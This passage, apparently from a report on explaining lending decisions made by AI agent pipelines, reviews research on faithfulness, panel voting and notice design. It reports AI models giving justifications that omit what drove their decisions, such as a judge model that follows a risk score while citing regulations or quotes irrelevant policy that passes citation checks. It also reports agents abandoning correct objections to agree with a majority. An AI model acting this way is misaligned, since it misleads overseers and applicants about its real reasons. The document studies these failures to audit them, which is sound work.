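Justifications leave out even more. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, each with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the visible answer for words related to the hint.

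| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only the answer | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The hint appeared in the reasoning in about 88% of cases and in the answer in about 33%. The gap varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but in none of its 819 answers, while Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it only in its reasoning in about 20% of cases. The gap also varied with the kind of hint. When the hint was the model's own supposed earlier answer, it appeared only in the reasoning in 72% of cases, compared with 39% when it was a professor's opinion. An underwriting agent that can see an earlier denial of the same applicant might similarly follow it and justify the new denial by income alone.

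These percentages are rough because Young's keywords included common words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons, and the search missed paraphrases. In related work, Young found that the method of classifying responses could change measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. But the difference between 88% and 33% is large enough that a lender with access to both texts should first look in the reasoning for factors to test.

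Asking a model directly what influences it doesn't work well either. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open models predict loan repayment, company bankruptcy and the expiry of professional licenses. They also asked each model whether a given fact would have a positive, negative or neutral effect on its prediction, and compared the answers with SHAP values from 250 cases per task. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, depending on the model and the wording of the question, compared with 33% for guessing. On loans, the models gave the right answer for 3 to 8 of the 12 numerical facts.

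AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models were reacting to the names of the facts, since a word like "profit" sounds good regardless of how the model uses the number. They asked the models about each fact in general, not about one applicant's decision, and today's larger models may do better. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats a model's account of itself as an unverified claim to check against SHAP, and a lender should treat an underwriter's justification the same way.

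### A judge that followed the score

*Who Makes the Decision?* provides the clearest test of a justification in a pipeline. In its cryptocurrency pipeline, an override produced most of the flags, but a language model called the judge wrote justifications citing financial regulations. The researchers tested the judge alone on 76 sets of evidence. They showed it each set with a risk score of 0.10 and again with 0.90, keeping everything else identical, and repeated every test five times.

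Of the 76 sets of evidence, 24 used an invented policy with known answers. Another 28 described money-laundering cases in plain language. Half of these cases broke the rules, and the other half were nearly identical but complied. The remaining 24 described real Bitcoin transactions using anonymous features that no reader could interpret.

The researchers also tried two sets of instructions. The pipeline's own instructions told the judge to match its verdict to a risk level derived from the score, while the neutral instructions described the score as an uncertain estimate. The table shows how many percentage points the share of flagged cases rose when the score increased from 0.10 to 0.90.

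| Model | Plain-language cases, pipeline's instructions | Plain-language cases, neutral instructions | Bitcoin cases, pipeline's instructions | Bitcoin cases, neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (the deployed model) | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

With the pipeline's instructions, changing the score reversed nearly all of the deployed model's verdicts. The larger models resisted when they could read the evidence, but on the Bitcoin transactions all four models followed the score every time. Neutral instructions reduced this effect in most cases. However, Qwen 14B's result of 0 on the Bitcoin cases doesn't indicate good judgment, because the model never flagged anything.

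The judge was partly following its instructions. The researchers also point out that relying on a fairly accurate score is reasonable when the evidence is unreadable. But the deployed model still relied on the score when readable evidence contradicted it. In those tests it followed the wrong score in 96% of calls, compared with 42% for Qwen 14B and 16% for Llama 70B. Someone reading its justification would see an argument from regulations, even though the score had determined the verdict.

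### Citations that are real but don't apply

A lender might trust a justification more if it quoted the lending policy. To test this, the same researchers kept the facts of the plain-language cases and replaced the relevant regulations with passages about a different kind of money laundering. They also hid the risk score so it couldn't affect the verdict.

Without the right passages, the deployed model still flagged 90% of the rule-breaking cases, compared with 100% when it had them. Llama 70B flagged at least 97%. Only Qwen 14B with neutral instructions showed a clear drop, from 99% to 41%. The models often quoted an irrelevant passage word for word as the basis for the flag. Llama 8B did so in 50 of 123 flags, Llama 70B in 103 of 138 and Qwen 14B in 87 of 98.

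All of these quotations passed the pipeline's citation check, which only looked for matching text in the source. In the full pipeline, this check caught invented citations, removing at least one unsupported citation from 37 of 160 assessments, but it couldn't detect when a real passage was irrelevant to the case. The pipeline's other check, the gate, compared the verdict with the cited passages but didn't receive the facts about the transaction's behavior, so it couldn't detect whether the passages applied either.

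The equivalent at a lender would be an underwriting agent that rejects a salaried applicant and correctly quotes the policy on self-employed applicants. Someone on the lender's staff can usually spot this quickly, but only by checking the quotation against the applicant's circumstances as well as the policy document.

### Hiding the score

To keep the judge from copying scores, the researchers hid every score in the 120 cases from their main audit, along with any field that would give away the answer. Llama 8B then flagged every response. With the scores visible, it had flagged 86% of the responses for legitimate transactions with high scores and none for those with low scores, so it had apparently been relying on the score to distinguish them.

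Qwen 14B seemed to do better. It flagged 75% of the responses for the eight illicit transactions, up from none. But it also flagged 72% of the responses for legitimate transactions with high scores, and only 37% for legitimate ones with low scores. The scores were hidden, so this difference needed an explanation.

The researchers found traces of the score in the evidence. The investigating agent could see the score while gathering evidence, and it worked differently on high-score cases. Given one high-score and one low-score case, a simple classifier could tell which was which about 80% of the time, using features such as the number of wallet lookups, the number of tool errors and whether the agent had used up its allowed steps. With shuffled labels, the classifier did no better than chance. The searches for regulations also depended on the score. On the plain-language cases, they found only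 14% of the passages specific to the case, while searches built from the facts found 52%.

A lender could run into the same problem if its intake agent saw the fraud score first and ordered extra checks for high scores. The underwriter could then respond to the amount of material in the file without seeing the score. To prevent this, the lender would have to hide the score from every agent that gathers evidence, or gather the evidence before calculating the score.

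Hiding the score makes sense only if the lender doesn't want the underwriter to use it. If the score is a legitimate part of the decision, the lender should leave it in and test whether it changed the recommendation. If it did, the reasons given should include the facts behind the score, even if the underwriter's justification mentions only income.

### Summaries written from attribution scores

The third kind of text avoids some of these problems because the language model doesn't have to explain itself. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) separates two jobs that a model could do in credit risk. A translator puts the attribution scores it is given into words, while an autonomous explainer works out the important factors without them. Even in translation, which sounds like the safer job, models make mistakes that an applicant couldn't detect.

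Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, studied translation on four public datasets about credit, employment, secondary school and law school admission. They trained a model on each dataset, took 100 people it would have rejected, and computed SHAP values for them. Five language models then received each person's profile and the three factors with the largest SHAP values, and wrote an explanation. Another language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and the researchers compared them with the original numbers. Of 100 extractions they checked by hand, 94 were fully correct.

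The table gives the share of claims that were correct across the 400 cases.

| Model | Value of the factor | Direction of its effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

In 86% of the errors in direction, the models presented a favorable factor as a reason for the refusal. The two smallest models did this with more than half of the favorable factors they described, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. In the German credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favor, but GPT-4o mini described it as a weakness every time because it sounds like one.

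*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports the same mistake in a loan system. The system's prompt gave a language model the applicant's profile, the top four factors and the direction of each factor's effect, and told it to avoid numbers. In the case the researchers audited, the model's text reversed the direction of three factors. This is only one case, and the model was small, with 2.7 billion parameters. But the prompt contained the usual precautions, and the researchers concluded that a lender has to check the text after the model writes it.

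The models made up some of the reasons. In a third of the school cases, the top three factors all favored the student, so none of them explained the refusal. Two of the models then presented strengths as weaknesses, writing that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes replaced an employee's real data with the typical value for successful employees and based a reason on it. It wrote that people who had received job offers from other companies had few such offers, and that this might suggest a lack of confidence.

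The study's design probably made invented reasons more common in the school case. To get enough refusals, the researchers turned down any student with a predicted risk of at least 10%, so many of those refused had good records. They also gave the writer the three largest factors, whether these helped or hurt the student. A lender can avoid much of the problem by giving the writer only the factors that counted against the applicant, although the writer could still misuse other facts from the applicant's profile.

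The errors were also more common for women than for men. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience was always favorable, but GPT-4o mini presented it as unfavorable in 37 of 39 cases. The model made this mistake for men and women alike, but women were twice as likely to have that much experience. As a result, it described the direction of the most important factor correctly for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

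Removing gender and age from the input didn't prevent this, because the model was reacting to the work experience. It also led GPT-4o mini to misstate more facts about women and younger employees. The two most faithful models showed no significant differences of this kind. However, 38% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations for non-white law school applicants included a statement that race had played no part, compared with 12% of those for white applicants. The explanations had a 250-word limit, and those with such a statement covered fewer of the applicant's other details.

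### More steps, less agreement with the model

Splitting the writing of an explanation into several steps doesn't necessarily make the explanation more faithful. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, compared two ways of explaining a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. One used a single prompt, and the other used four steps: interpreting the data, applying medical guidelines, considering possible diagnoses and writing the final text. Both ran on the same small Llama model and explained the same 38 cases, but only 14 cases had SHAP results for comparison.

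| Average over 14 cases | Single prompt | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the top three SHAP factors | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Plausibility | 0.671 | 0.700 |
| Use of medical guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |

Overlap is measured by Jaccard similarity, which gives a score of 0.2 to two lists of three factors with one factor in common. Both methods therefore did poorly, but the four-step pipeline did worse, though its text scored slightly higher for plausibility. It also agreed with the direction of the prediction less often, in 11 of the 14 cases compared with 13 for the other method.

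The comparison is weak evidence about pipelines in general. With so few cases, the uncertainty ranges for overlap and plausibility were wide and intersected. The writers also saw only the patient's data and the predicted risk, without the SHAP scores, so they explained why a patient like this might die and could only guess what the prediction model had used. The only clear difference was in the use of guidelines, and a step that consults guidelines naturally produces text about them. Similarly, a step that consults lending policy would probably make the reasons for a denial sound better founded without bringing them closer to the credit model's calculation.

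### Whether people do any better

People also explain their decisions after the fact, and their explanations may be wrong. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by lawyers at the US firm Debevoise, questions whether a loan officer really knows how much her view of the economy influenced a denial, or why she doubted that an applicant's side income would last. Several people who interview the same job candidate may each give a different reason for hiring them. The lawyers think critics are asking language models for something that people can't provide.

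The law firm Debevoise distinguishes "model explainability", a full account of how every factor combined to produce the output, from "rationale explainability", which identifies the factors that mattered most. US credit law requires only rationale explainability. The firm argues that for most decisions made with generative AI, companies can already give as much explanation as we expect from people. It compares this to explaining that a patient fell ill because they were run down and caught a virus at a party, which is useful and accurate even though nobody could trace every cell involved.

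This is a good argument against requiring lenders to explain a neural network completely before they may use it. But the lender still has to find out which factors mattered most, and Debevoise concedes that a model's own answer "almost certainly won't be accurate". Debevoise's example of an acceptable résumé tool assumes that the tool could name the two factors that weighed most heavily. The experiments with hints, scores and religion show that a model often can't do this reliably, so the lender would have to identify the factors by testing.

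Software is easier to test than people. A lender can give the underwriting agent the same file a hundred times with a different fraud score, and earlier runs won't affect later ones. It can't do that with a loan officer, who would remember the file. Because this better evidence is available, it is reasonable to expect more from the lender than a sincere account from whoever made the decision.

Scale is another difference. A loan officer's unstated preference affects only the applications she handles, and a colleague may have the opposite preference. If a lender uses one model for every application, the model's unstated preference of three percentage points affects all of them.

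### Tests that would make a written reason usable

None of this means that lenders should throw the written texts away. They are a cheap source of suggestions about what to test, and a suggestion that passes can go into a notice. These are the tests that matter most:

| What the lender does | What would count against the written reason |
|---|---|
| Changes the fact that the reason cites, then reruns the decision | The decision stays the same |
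| Changes a score or fact that the reason omits | The decision changes |
| Compares each figure, direction and rank with the trace and the attribution scores | Any of them differs |
| Compares each figure with the original document | The figure is wrong |
| Replaces a cited policy passage with one that doesn't apply | The recommendation stays the same |
| Compares error rates in the texts across groups of applicants | One group gets more false statements |

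If either of two grounds was enough to deny the applicant, the lender has to remove one before running the first test on the other. The result can also be due to chance. Even if 20 reruns with a changed fact all give the original decision, the true rate of different decisions could still be as high as 14%.

The second test is harder because the written reasons omit far more of the facts in a file than a lender can test for every applicant. Arcuschin and colleagues' method can narrow them down. A lender could run it on thousands of past or synthetic files to find factors that influence its underwriter but don't appear in the written reasons, then test only those factors on each new denial. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to favor or disfavor certain applicants, the method found 34 of 40 such biases. It can't find a factor that nobody proposes, so a lender should add its own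 suggestions, starting with every score that the underwriter sees.

A reason can also be true and still reveal too little. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which evaluates explanations with counterfactual experiments, describes cases where a reader couldn't predict the model's action from its reasoning. Someone who reads the underwriter's justification should be able to predict what the underwriter would recommend if the cited fact were different. If employees who have read the justification can't predict this more accurately than colleagues who haven't, it is too vague to use.

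For the applicant whose payslip the intake agent misread, the justification was that an income of $2,300 was insufficient. Suppose the lender raises the figure to $2,800 and the underwriter approves her in all 20 reruns. The lender then restores the $2,300, lowers the displayed fraud score from 0.10 to 0, and still gets 20 denials. These results support the claim that her income, not her fraud score, led to the denial. The $2,300 in the justification also matches the trace. But it does not match her payslip, so the lender should correct her file and decide again before sending her any reason.

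## Giving reasons when agents vote or debate

A lender that doesn't want one underwriting agent to decide alone can have three agents judge the same file, then follow the majority or let them discuss the case. Even if each agent's reason for its own judgment passes every test of faithfulness, there may be no such reason for the panel's decision.

### A denial that no majority can explain

Suppose the lender gives credit only to applicants with a verified income and affordable debt. Three agents read one applicant's file and vote.

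| | Income verified? | Debt affordable? | Grant credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every agent applied the rule correctly. The panel denies the loan by two votes to one, but each ground for denial has only one supporter, because two of the three agents think the applicant's income is verified and two think her debt is affordable.

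Legal scholars found this problem in courts. Kornhauser and Sager illustrate it in *The Many as One* (2004) with a contract dispute in which the defendant is liable only if there was a contract and he breached it. One judge accepts both points and each of the others accepts only one. Most judges therefore find the defendant not liable and he wins, although most think there was a contract and most think he breached it.

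The problem gets worse with more conditions. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different point, so all three vote no, even though a majority accepts each point. If the lender also required a long credit history, its three agents could unanimously deny someone, each for a reason the other two reject.

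List and Pettit proved that majority voting isn't the only method with this problem. They showed that no voting rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of opinions, provided each voter's own opinions are logically coherent.
- It gives every voter the same weight.
- It settles every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.
- The group takes a position on every question, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from the positions it has taken.

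The lender's table proves this for three voters. Two agents think her income is verified, two think her debt is affordable, and two think she fails to meet both conditions together. A rule that treats all agents and all questions alike must accept all three statements or reject all three, since each has two votes. Accepting them all is contradictory, and so is rejecting them all, because the panel would then hold that she meets both conditions while denying that she meets either one.

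### How much each vote counted

Each agent's degree of responsibility for the outcome shrinks as the majority grows. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6. Each winning voter's responsibility would be 1/501 after a 1,001–0 vote and 1 after a 6–5 vote. In the lender's 2–1 denial, agents 2 and 3 each have a responsibility of 1.

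If all eleven of a lender's agents object to an applicant's debt, the debt is a principal reason for the denial, even if each agent's responsibility is only 1/6. Lowering the debt would change every vote at once, so the debt is a but-for cause of the denial, while no single vote is. The lender should therefore test the agents' reasons directly, by changing the facts and rerunning the votes.

In the 2–1 denial, both grounds pass this test, although only one agent relied on each. If the applicant proved her income, agent 3 would switch and she would get the loan. If she reduced her debt, agent 2 would switch, with the same result. After a unanimous denial on three different grounds, she would have to resolve two of them to get the loan.

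Some panels give certain agents more weight. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a vote in which one voter has eight votes, another has three, and both are on the winning side. The larger voter has a responsibility of 1. The smaller one has 1/2, because its three votes would decide the result if the larger voter split its votes 4–4. A software agent with eight votes would probably have to cast them together. Then the smaller agent could never affect the outcome, and its reasons wouldn't belong in a notice.

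### What the lender can report

The lender could have the agents vote on each condition and derive the outcome from the results. In the example, the panel accepts both conditions, so the applicant gets her loan. Whenever this panel denies someone, a majority has rejected at least one condition, which the lender can name in the notice. However, the lender will sometimes make a loan that most, or even all, of its agents oppose. This may be acceptable, since for each objection, two agents read the same documents and disagreed. But if agent 3 was the only one to notice that the payslip didn't match the bank statement, the other two have outvoted the agent that found the problem.

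The outcome can also depend on how the lender divides up the conditions. Suppose debt is affordable only if both the monthly payments and the total owed are low enough. A majority could accept each part while a different majority rejects affordability as a whole, so the same dilemma arises within a single condition. List and Pettit note that people often disagree about which questions should come first.

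Language models may agree more about conditions than about outcomes. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 19 models compared pairs of chatbot responses. When two models preferred different responses, they agreed on 85.9% of their judgments about specific attributes, compared with 91.9% when they preferred the same one, so much of their disagreement was apparently about how to weigh the attributes. A lender whose agents vote on conditions replaces that weighing with a fixed rule.

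Another option is to give one agent's reasons as the reasons for the whole panel. If agent 2 writes them, the notice will mention the applicant's debt and omit her income. Reducing her debt would change the decision, but she might have found it much easier to send another payslip. The lender could avoid the omission by letting agent 2 decide alone, but then it wouldn't need the other agents.

One agent can represent the panel fairly if the agents differ only in how strict they are. Such agents can be lined up by strictness so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. List and Pettit cite a proof that when an odd number of voters can be lined up this way, the middle voter agrees with the majority on every question. The three agents in the example can't be lined up this way.

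The lender could instead report each agent's reasons separately. Regulation B allows something similar when one notice covers several creditors. Under comment 9(g)-1 from the CFPB, the notice must name each creditor and either give its main reasons, clearly showing which belong to whom, or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. Three agents at one lender aren't three creditors, so the comment doesn't apply to them, but the lender can borrow the format:

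"Two of our three automated reviews opposed your application. One could not verify your income. The other found your debt too high."

This notice is accurate and gives the applicant both grounds that made a difference. It also reveals that the reviews disagreed, which a lender may not like but which could help her contest the decision. The main drawback is length. Three agents with two reasons each would produce six, more than the four the CFPB considers useful, and a panel of eleven would have to merge its reasons.

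A lender could report only the grounds that most of the denying agents share. This would keep the notice short, and it works well when eleven agents object to the same debt. In the example, though, the two denying agents share no ground, so the lender would have nothing to report, even though the law requires it to disclose the principal reasons.

To avoid this, the lender could let a denial stand only when the agents share a ground, and send other cases to an employee. List and Pettit discuss a stricter version, in which a group adopts a position only if a large enough majority supports it. With two conditions and one outcome, the group will not contradict itself if it requires more than two-thirds, which for three agents means all of them. No position in the table has that much support, so the panel would decide nothing. List and Pettit warn that such a group may never get anything done.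 A lender has 30 days to notify an applicant once her application is complete, so it can refer some cases to employees, but probably not most of them.

If the panel has already denied the loan by voting on the outcome, the most honest notice gives the agents' reasons separately. A lender that is still designing its panel should consider having the agents vote on the conditions, because every denial would then have a ground with majority support. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, recommended that judges facing the paradox take a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing questions such as whether the outcome matters more than the rationale. A lender should choose its method before any applications arrive, because choosing after seeing the votes would in effect be choosing who gets the loan.

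### Whether discussion produces real agreement

List and Pettit also considered whether a group could avoid the dilemma by talking until its members' views converged. Language models often converge, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with the arguments.

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven companies judge whether computer programs were correct. The models first voted separately, then voted again after seeing each other's verdicts and short extracts of reasoning. Shu also repeated the second vote with less information or with false information. The table covers the 280 programs with usable votes in every version.

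| What the models saw before the second vote | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|
| First vote, for comparison | 43% |
| Only an instruction to look again carefully | 84% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasoning | 90% |
| The others' verdicts and reasoning | 94% |

Most of the convergence happened when the models looked again, and seeing the others' reasoning added only about four percentage points. When models switched after a real discussion, 96.3% of the switches were toward the majority they had been shown. The figure was nearly as high, at 89.5%, when the majority was random. One model had found a real bug but gave in, writing, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation." If an agent dropped its objection to a loan applicant's payslip because the majority disagreed, it would leave nothing useful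 to put in a notice.

Discussion also made the panel's mistakes harder to detect. Shu could follow 291 programs through three rounds of discussion. The majority was wrong on 24 of them at first, and the vote was split in 16 of those cases. After the third round it was wrong on 22, always unanimously. An employee who reviewed only split votes would have caught two-thirds of the errors before the discussion and none afterward. Several of the judges were small or old models, and Shu had to drop about half the programs, mostly contested ones, because some responses were unreadable.

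Following the majority isn't always harmful. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested five copies of GPT-4o on questions where they had disagreed. When the agents reconsidered without seeing any other answers, 37% of their answers changed. Of the answers that stayed the same in that test, 29.3% changed to another agent's answer when the agents saw only what the others had chosen. These switches changed 349 answers from wrong to right and 295 from right to wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316 cases. Over the full set of questions, the majority was right 77.35% of the time both after a full discussion and after separate reconsideration.

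Discussion can change individual decisions even when overall accuracy stays about the same. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), the overall accuracy of three copies of GLM-4.6 went from 76.0% to 75.5% after discussion, but discussion turned 6 of 152 correct majority answers wrong and corrected 5 of 48 wrong ones. If these had been loan applications, discussion would have changed the outcome for 11 people, and each would need to know what changed their outcome.

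In other experiments, agents rarely changed their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents debating 50 opinion questions changed their answers in 4.1% to 5.2% of turns, even in groups with models from different families. The model jurors in *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) were also hard to persuade. The tasks differ too much to say which result a lender should expect. The jury study recommends comparing final votes with first votes, which would show a lender whether its agents' votes changed during discussion.

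Agents that come to agree through discussion may still not share the same reasoning. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) studied 1,980 discussions among groups of five agents on topics from citizens' assemblies. The groups matched humans on the quality of the process but made only small gains on an index of shared reasoning, and those gains were mostly on the more tractable questions.

A lender also shouldn't treat three agreeing agents as three separate confirmations. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured how often three copies of a model were right or wrong together. After twelve rounds of debate, the three copies were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered separately. Using different models doesn't remove the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A panel of nine can be worth about two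 independent judges, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) indicates.

### Whether the final reasons moved the votes

Batra and colleagues also tested whether an agent's written reasoning led it to change its answer. They made three small models answer immediately after reading the other agents' messages. Among agents that changed their answer in the debate, 48.5% to 65.4%, depending on the model, had already settled on the new one before writing any reasoning, compared with 12.6% to 35.4% of agents that changed their answer without seeing the others' messages.

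The other agents' arguments did matter, however. In one of the models, they accounted for 69% of a message's influence, and the bare answer accounted for the rest. Shu's finding that reasoning added little may differ because the studies measured different things. Shu counted unanimous panels, while Batra and colleagues measured how far a message shifted one agent's preference between two answers. If agent 1 switches to denial after reading agent 2's memo, the lender should look for the reason in that memo before relying on what agent 1 wrote afterward.

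How a lender describes its agents to each other can also affect the vote. In all three models, describing another agent as having a strong track record increased its influence more than describing it as a professor. A lender that labels one agent "our most accurate reviewer" should include the label in the trace, because it may have changed the decision.

An agent that gives in to other agents may still hold information that contradicts its new answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Depending on the model, 8% to 90% of agents that had first answered correctly switched to the wrong answer. Ni and Zou then looked in the models' internal activity for the unstated intermediate step, in this case Spain. In three of the four models,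 they found it clearly more often than an unrelated country, even though the agent was now answering Rome. This suggests that agreement in a transcript can overstate how far the others persuaded the agent, though it doesn't prove that the agent still believed its first answer.

Agents can also agree for incompatible reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) describes three agents that all correctly recommended atropine for a slow heartbeat but gave mutually exclusive accounts of how the drug works. A lender that took its reasons from whichever agent wrote last would miss this kind of conflict. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026), a paper on content moderation, treats such disagreement as information worth keeping. It measures the similarity of the agents' reasoning separately from whether their decisions match. A lender could use the same comparison to flag unanimous denials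 with dissimilar reasons.

Agents can also lose facts during a discussion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) used uncontroversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After several agents discussed the same cases, the final judgment was wrong in 19.2% of them. If agents discussing a loan lost the fact that the applicant had repaid a debt, their final summary could be coherent and still give her a false reason.

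### How often reruns change the votes or the reasons

A language model run several times on the same text can give the same verdict for different reasons. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had language models repeatedly check AI-written performance reviews and career statements against lists of requirements. The verdicts matched more than 99% of the time. To measure how consistent the reasons were, Shergadwala grouped near-identical ones and calculated the share of runs in the largest group. This share was above 90% when the model had to find a specific item in the text, between 35% and 83% for subjective qualities such as tone, and as low as 19% for word limits, because the model's word count changed between runs.

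Similarly, an underwriting agent might always find an applicant's debt too high but give a different total each time. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can check, which for a lender would include adding up debts. The measure was strict, so some of the reasons counted as different may have been paraphrases.

Verdicts were less stable in other tasks. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analyzed the same financial data three times, and the stronger models reached the same conclusion every time in 70% to 85% of cases. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six models applied written rules to customer support conversations. Each model's agreement with itself over three runs was between 0.74 and 0.97, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

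On a panel, the effect of this inconsistency depends on how close the vote was. Suppose each of the lender's three agents repeats its own vote in 90% of reruns, independently of the others. The panel would then repeat a unanimous denial in about 97% of reruns but a 2–1 denial in only 83%, which is less consistent than a single agent. A split vote is therefore a sign, available without rerunning the panel, that another run might have approved the applicant. The lender will see this sign only if it records the votes before the agents discuss the case.

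## Writing the notice and checking that it helps the person

Once a lender has found which component denied an applicant and which facts made the difference, it has to tell her in words she can use. Lenders usually rely on reason codes, short standard phrases that each stand for one factor. Regulation B includes a sample form with a list of them. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes several from that list, including "unable to verify income" and "length of employment".

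### From findings to reason codes

For a credit model, the mapping can be a fixed table in which the lender assigns each group of related inputs to a code. Software then prints the codes for the groups that lowered the score most. But an agent states its grounds in sentences, and some of those grounds fit no code.

| What the pipeline found | A code the lender might pick | What the applicant doesn't learn |
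|---|---|---|
| Income of $2,300 is too low for this loan | Income insufficient for amount of credit requested | The figure and the minimum |
| The payslip and bank statement show different pay | Unable to verify income | Which documents disagree |
| Her employer may close this year | Length of employment | The actual ground |
| Her phone number is on other people's applications | None fits | The actual ground |

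The form's list isn't exhaustive, so the lender can write "your employer may close this year" in its own words. Giving "length of employment" as the reason would be false if she has worked there for nine years, and it would encourage her to stay in a job that may disappear.

A catch-all code, such as "did not meet our lending standards", misleads in a different way. It suggests that the lender weighed her whole file and found it weak, when it may have rejected her because of a single fact. It also gives her nothing to check. Barocas and colleagues quote ECOA's legislative history, which shows that Congress wanted applicants to learn more than that they "do not meet a particular creditor's standards".

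Catch-all codes also hide problems from the lender. If a new version of the underwriting agent starts denying people over their employers' prospects, the monthly count of codes will show only a rise in "other". The lender should store the agent's original words beside each code and add a new code when the same reason keeps coming up and no existing code fits it.

Some grounds change meaning when the lender splits them into codes. Suppose the underwriter finds that an applicant could afford the loan if she had either a higher income or no car loan. One code for income and another for debts would suggest that she has to fix both.

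### Three notices for the misread payslip

Suppose the lender hasn't noticed that its intake agent misread the applicant's monthly income of $3,200 as $2,300. The shortest notice it could send gives only the reason:

> We denied your application. Principal reason: insufficient income.

A longer notice adds the figure and its source:

> We denied your application. The principal reason was insufficient income. We recorded your income as $2,300 a month, based on the payslip you uploaded on March 3.

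The longest also identifies the deciding component and offers a check:

> We denied your application, and the principal reason was insufficient income. Our software read your income as $2,300 a month from the payslip you uploaded on March 3, and our automated underwriter decided that this was too low for this loan. If the figure is wrong, you can reply with a clear copy of your payslip by April 3. An employee who can change the decision will check it and answer within ten days.

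| Purpose | Reason only | With the figure | With the figure and a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | Nothing looks wrong | She sees the wrong figure | She also knows how to get it fixed |
| Contest the decision | She has no facts to dispute | She can dispute the figure | Someone with authority must answer her |
| Do better next time | She may try to earn more | She has no target | She still has no target |
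| Expose discrimination | No help | No help | Little help, since she sees only her own case |

The additions match a distinction in *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. A rationale explanation gives the reasons, a data explanation covers the data used in this particular decision, and a responsibility explanation gives the person a contact for a human review. The ICO also wants organizations to describe what happens next, including how long a review takes and what the reviewer will consider.

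*Making agentic banking decisions contestable* (Contestability, 2026), a proposal by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, describes a similar invented case. A bank's agent mistakes a customer's monthly retainer for transfers between her own accounts and refuses her a loan. The notice identifies the excluded payments so she can explain them, and a reviewer corrects the mistake using her bank statements and contract.

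In Thornhill's other version of the case, the agent correctly applies a rule that excludes retainers with a notice period of less than 90 days. The customer accepts the calculation but asks why the rule exists, and the reviewer has no documented answer. The lender's longest notice also doesn't explain the reason for its $2,800 minimum. Someone could use the notice to get a wrong figure corrected, but if they objected to the minimum itself, they would need an answer from whoever sets the lender's policy.

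US federal law probably doesn't require the notice to include the figure, its source or the offer of a check, though an applicant in the EU could ask for the figure.

### What advice takes for granted

None of the three notices helps the applicant who does earn $2,300. Adding the $2,800 minimum would give her a target and turn the reason into a counterfactual explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual as one that changes as little as possible. Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactuals and principal reasons both rest on assumptions that often fail. Each of these assumptions is less safe when a chain of agents makes the decision.

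One assumption is that factors correspond to actions. A person can't change "income" directly. They can look for a better-paid job, ask for a raise or work more hours, and each takes a different amount of time and effort. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) write in *Algorithmic Recourse* that counterfactuals show people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there".

In a pipeline, the deciding component bases its decision on what earlier components recorded. If the intake agent misreads dark photos, an applicant could get a raise, photograph her new payslip in the same bad light and receive another denial. Scanning the payslip might help her most, but that has nothing to do with the factor in the notice.

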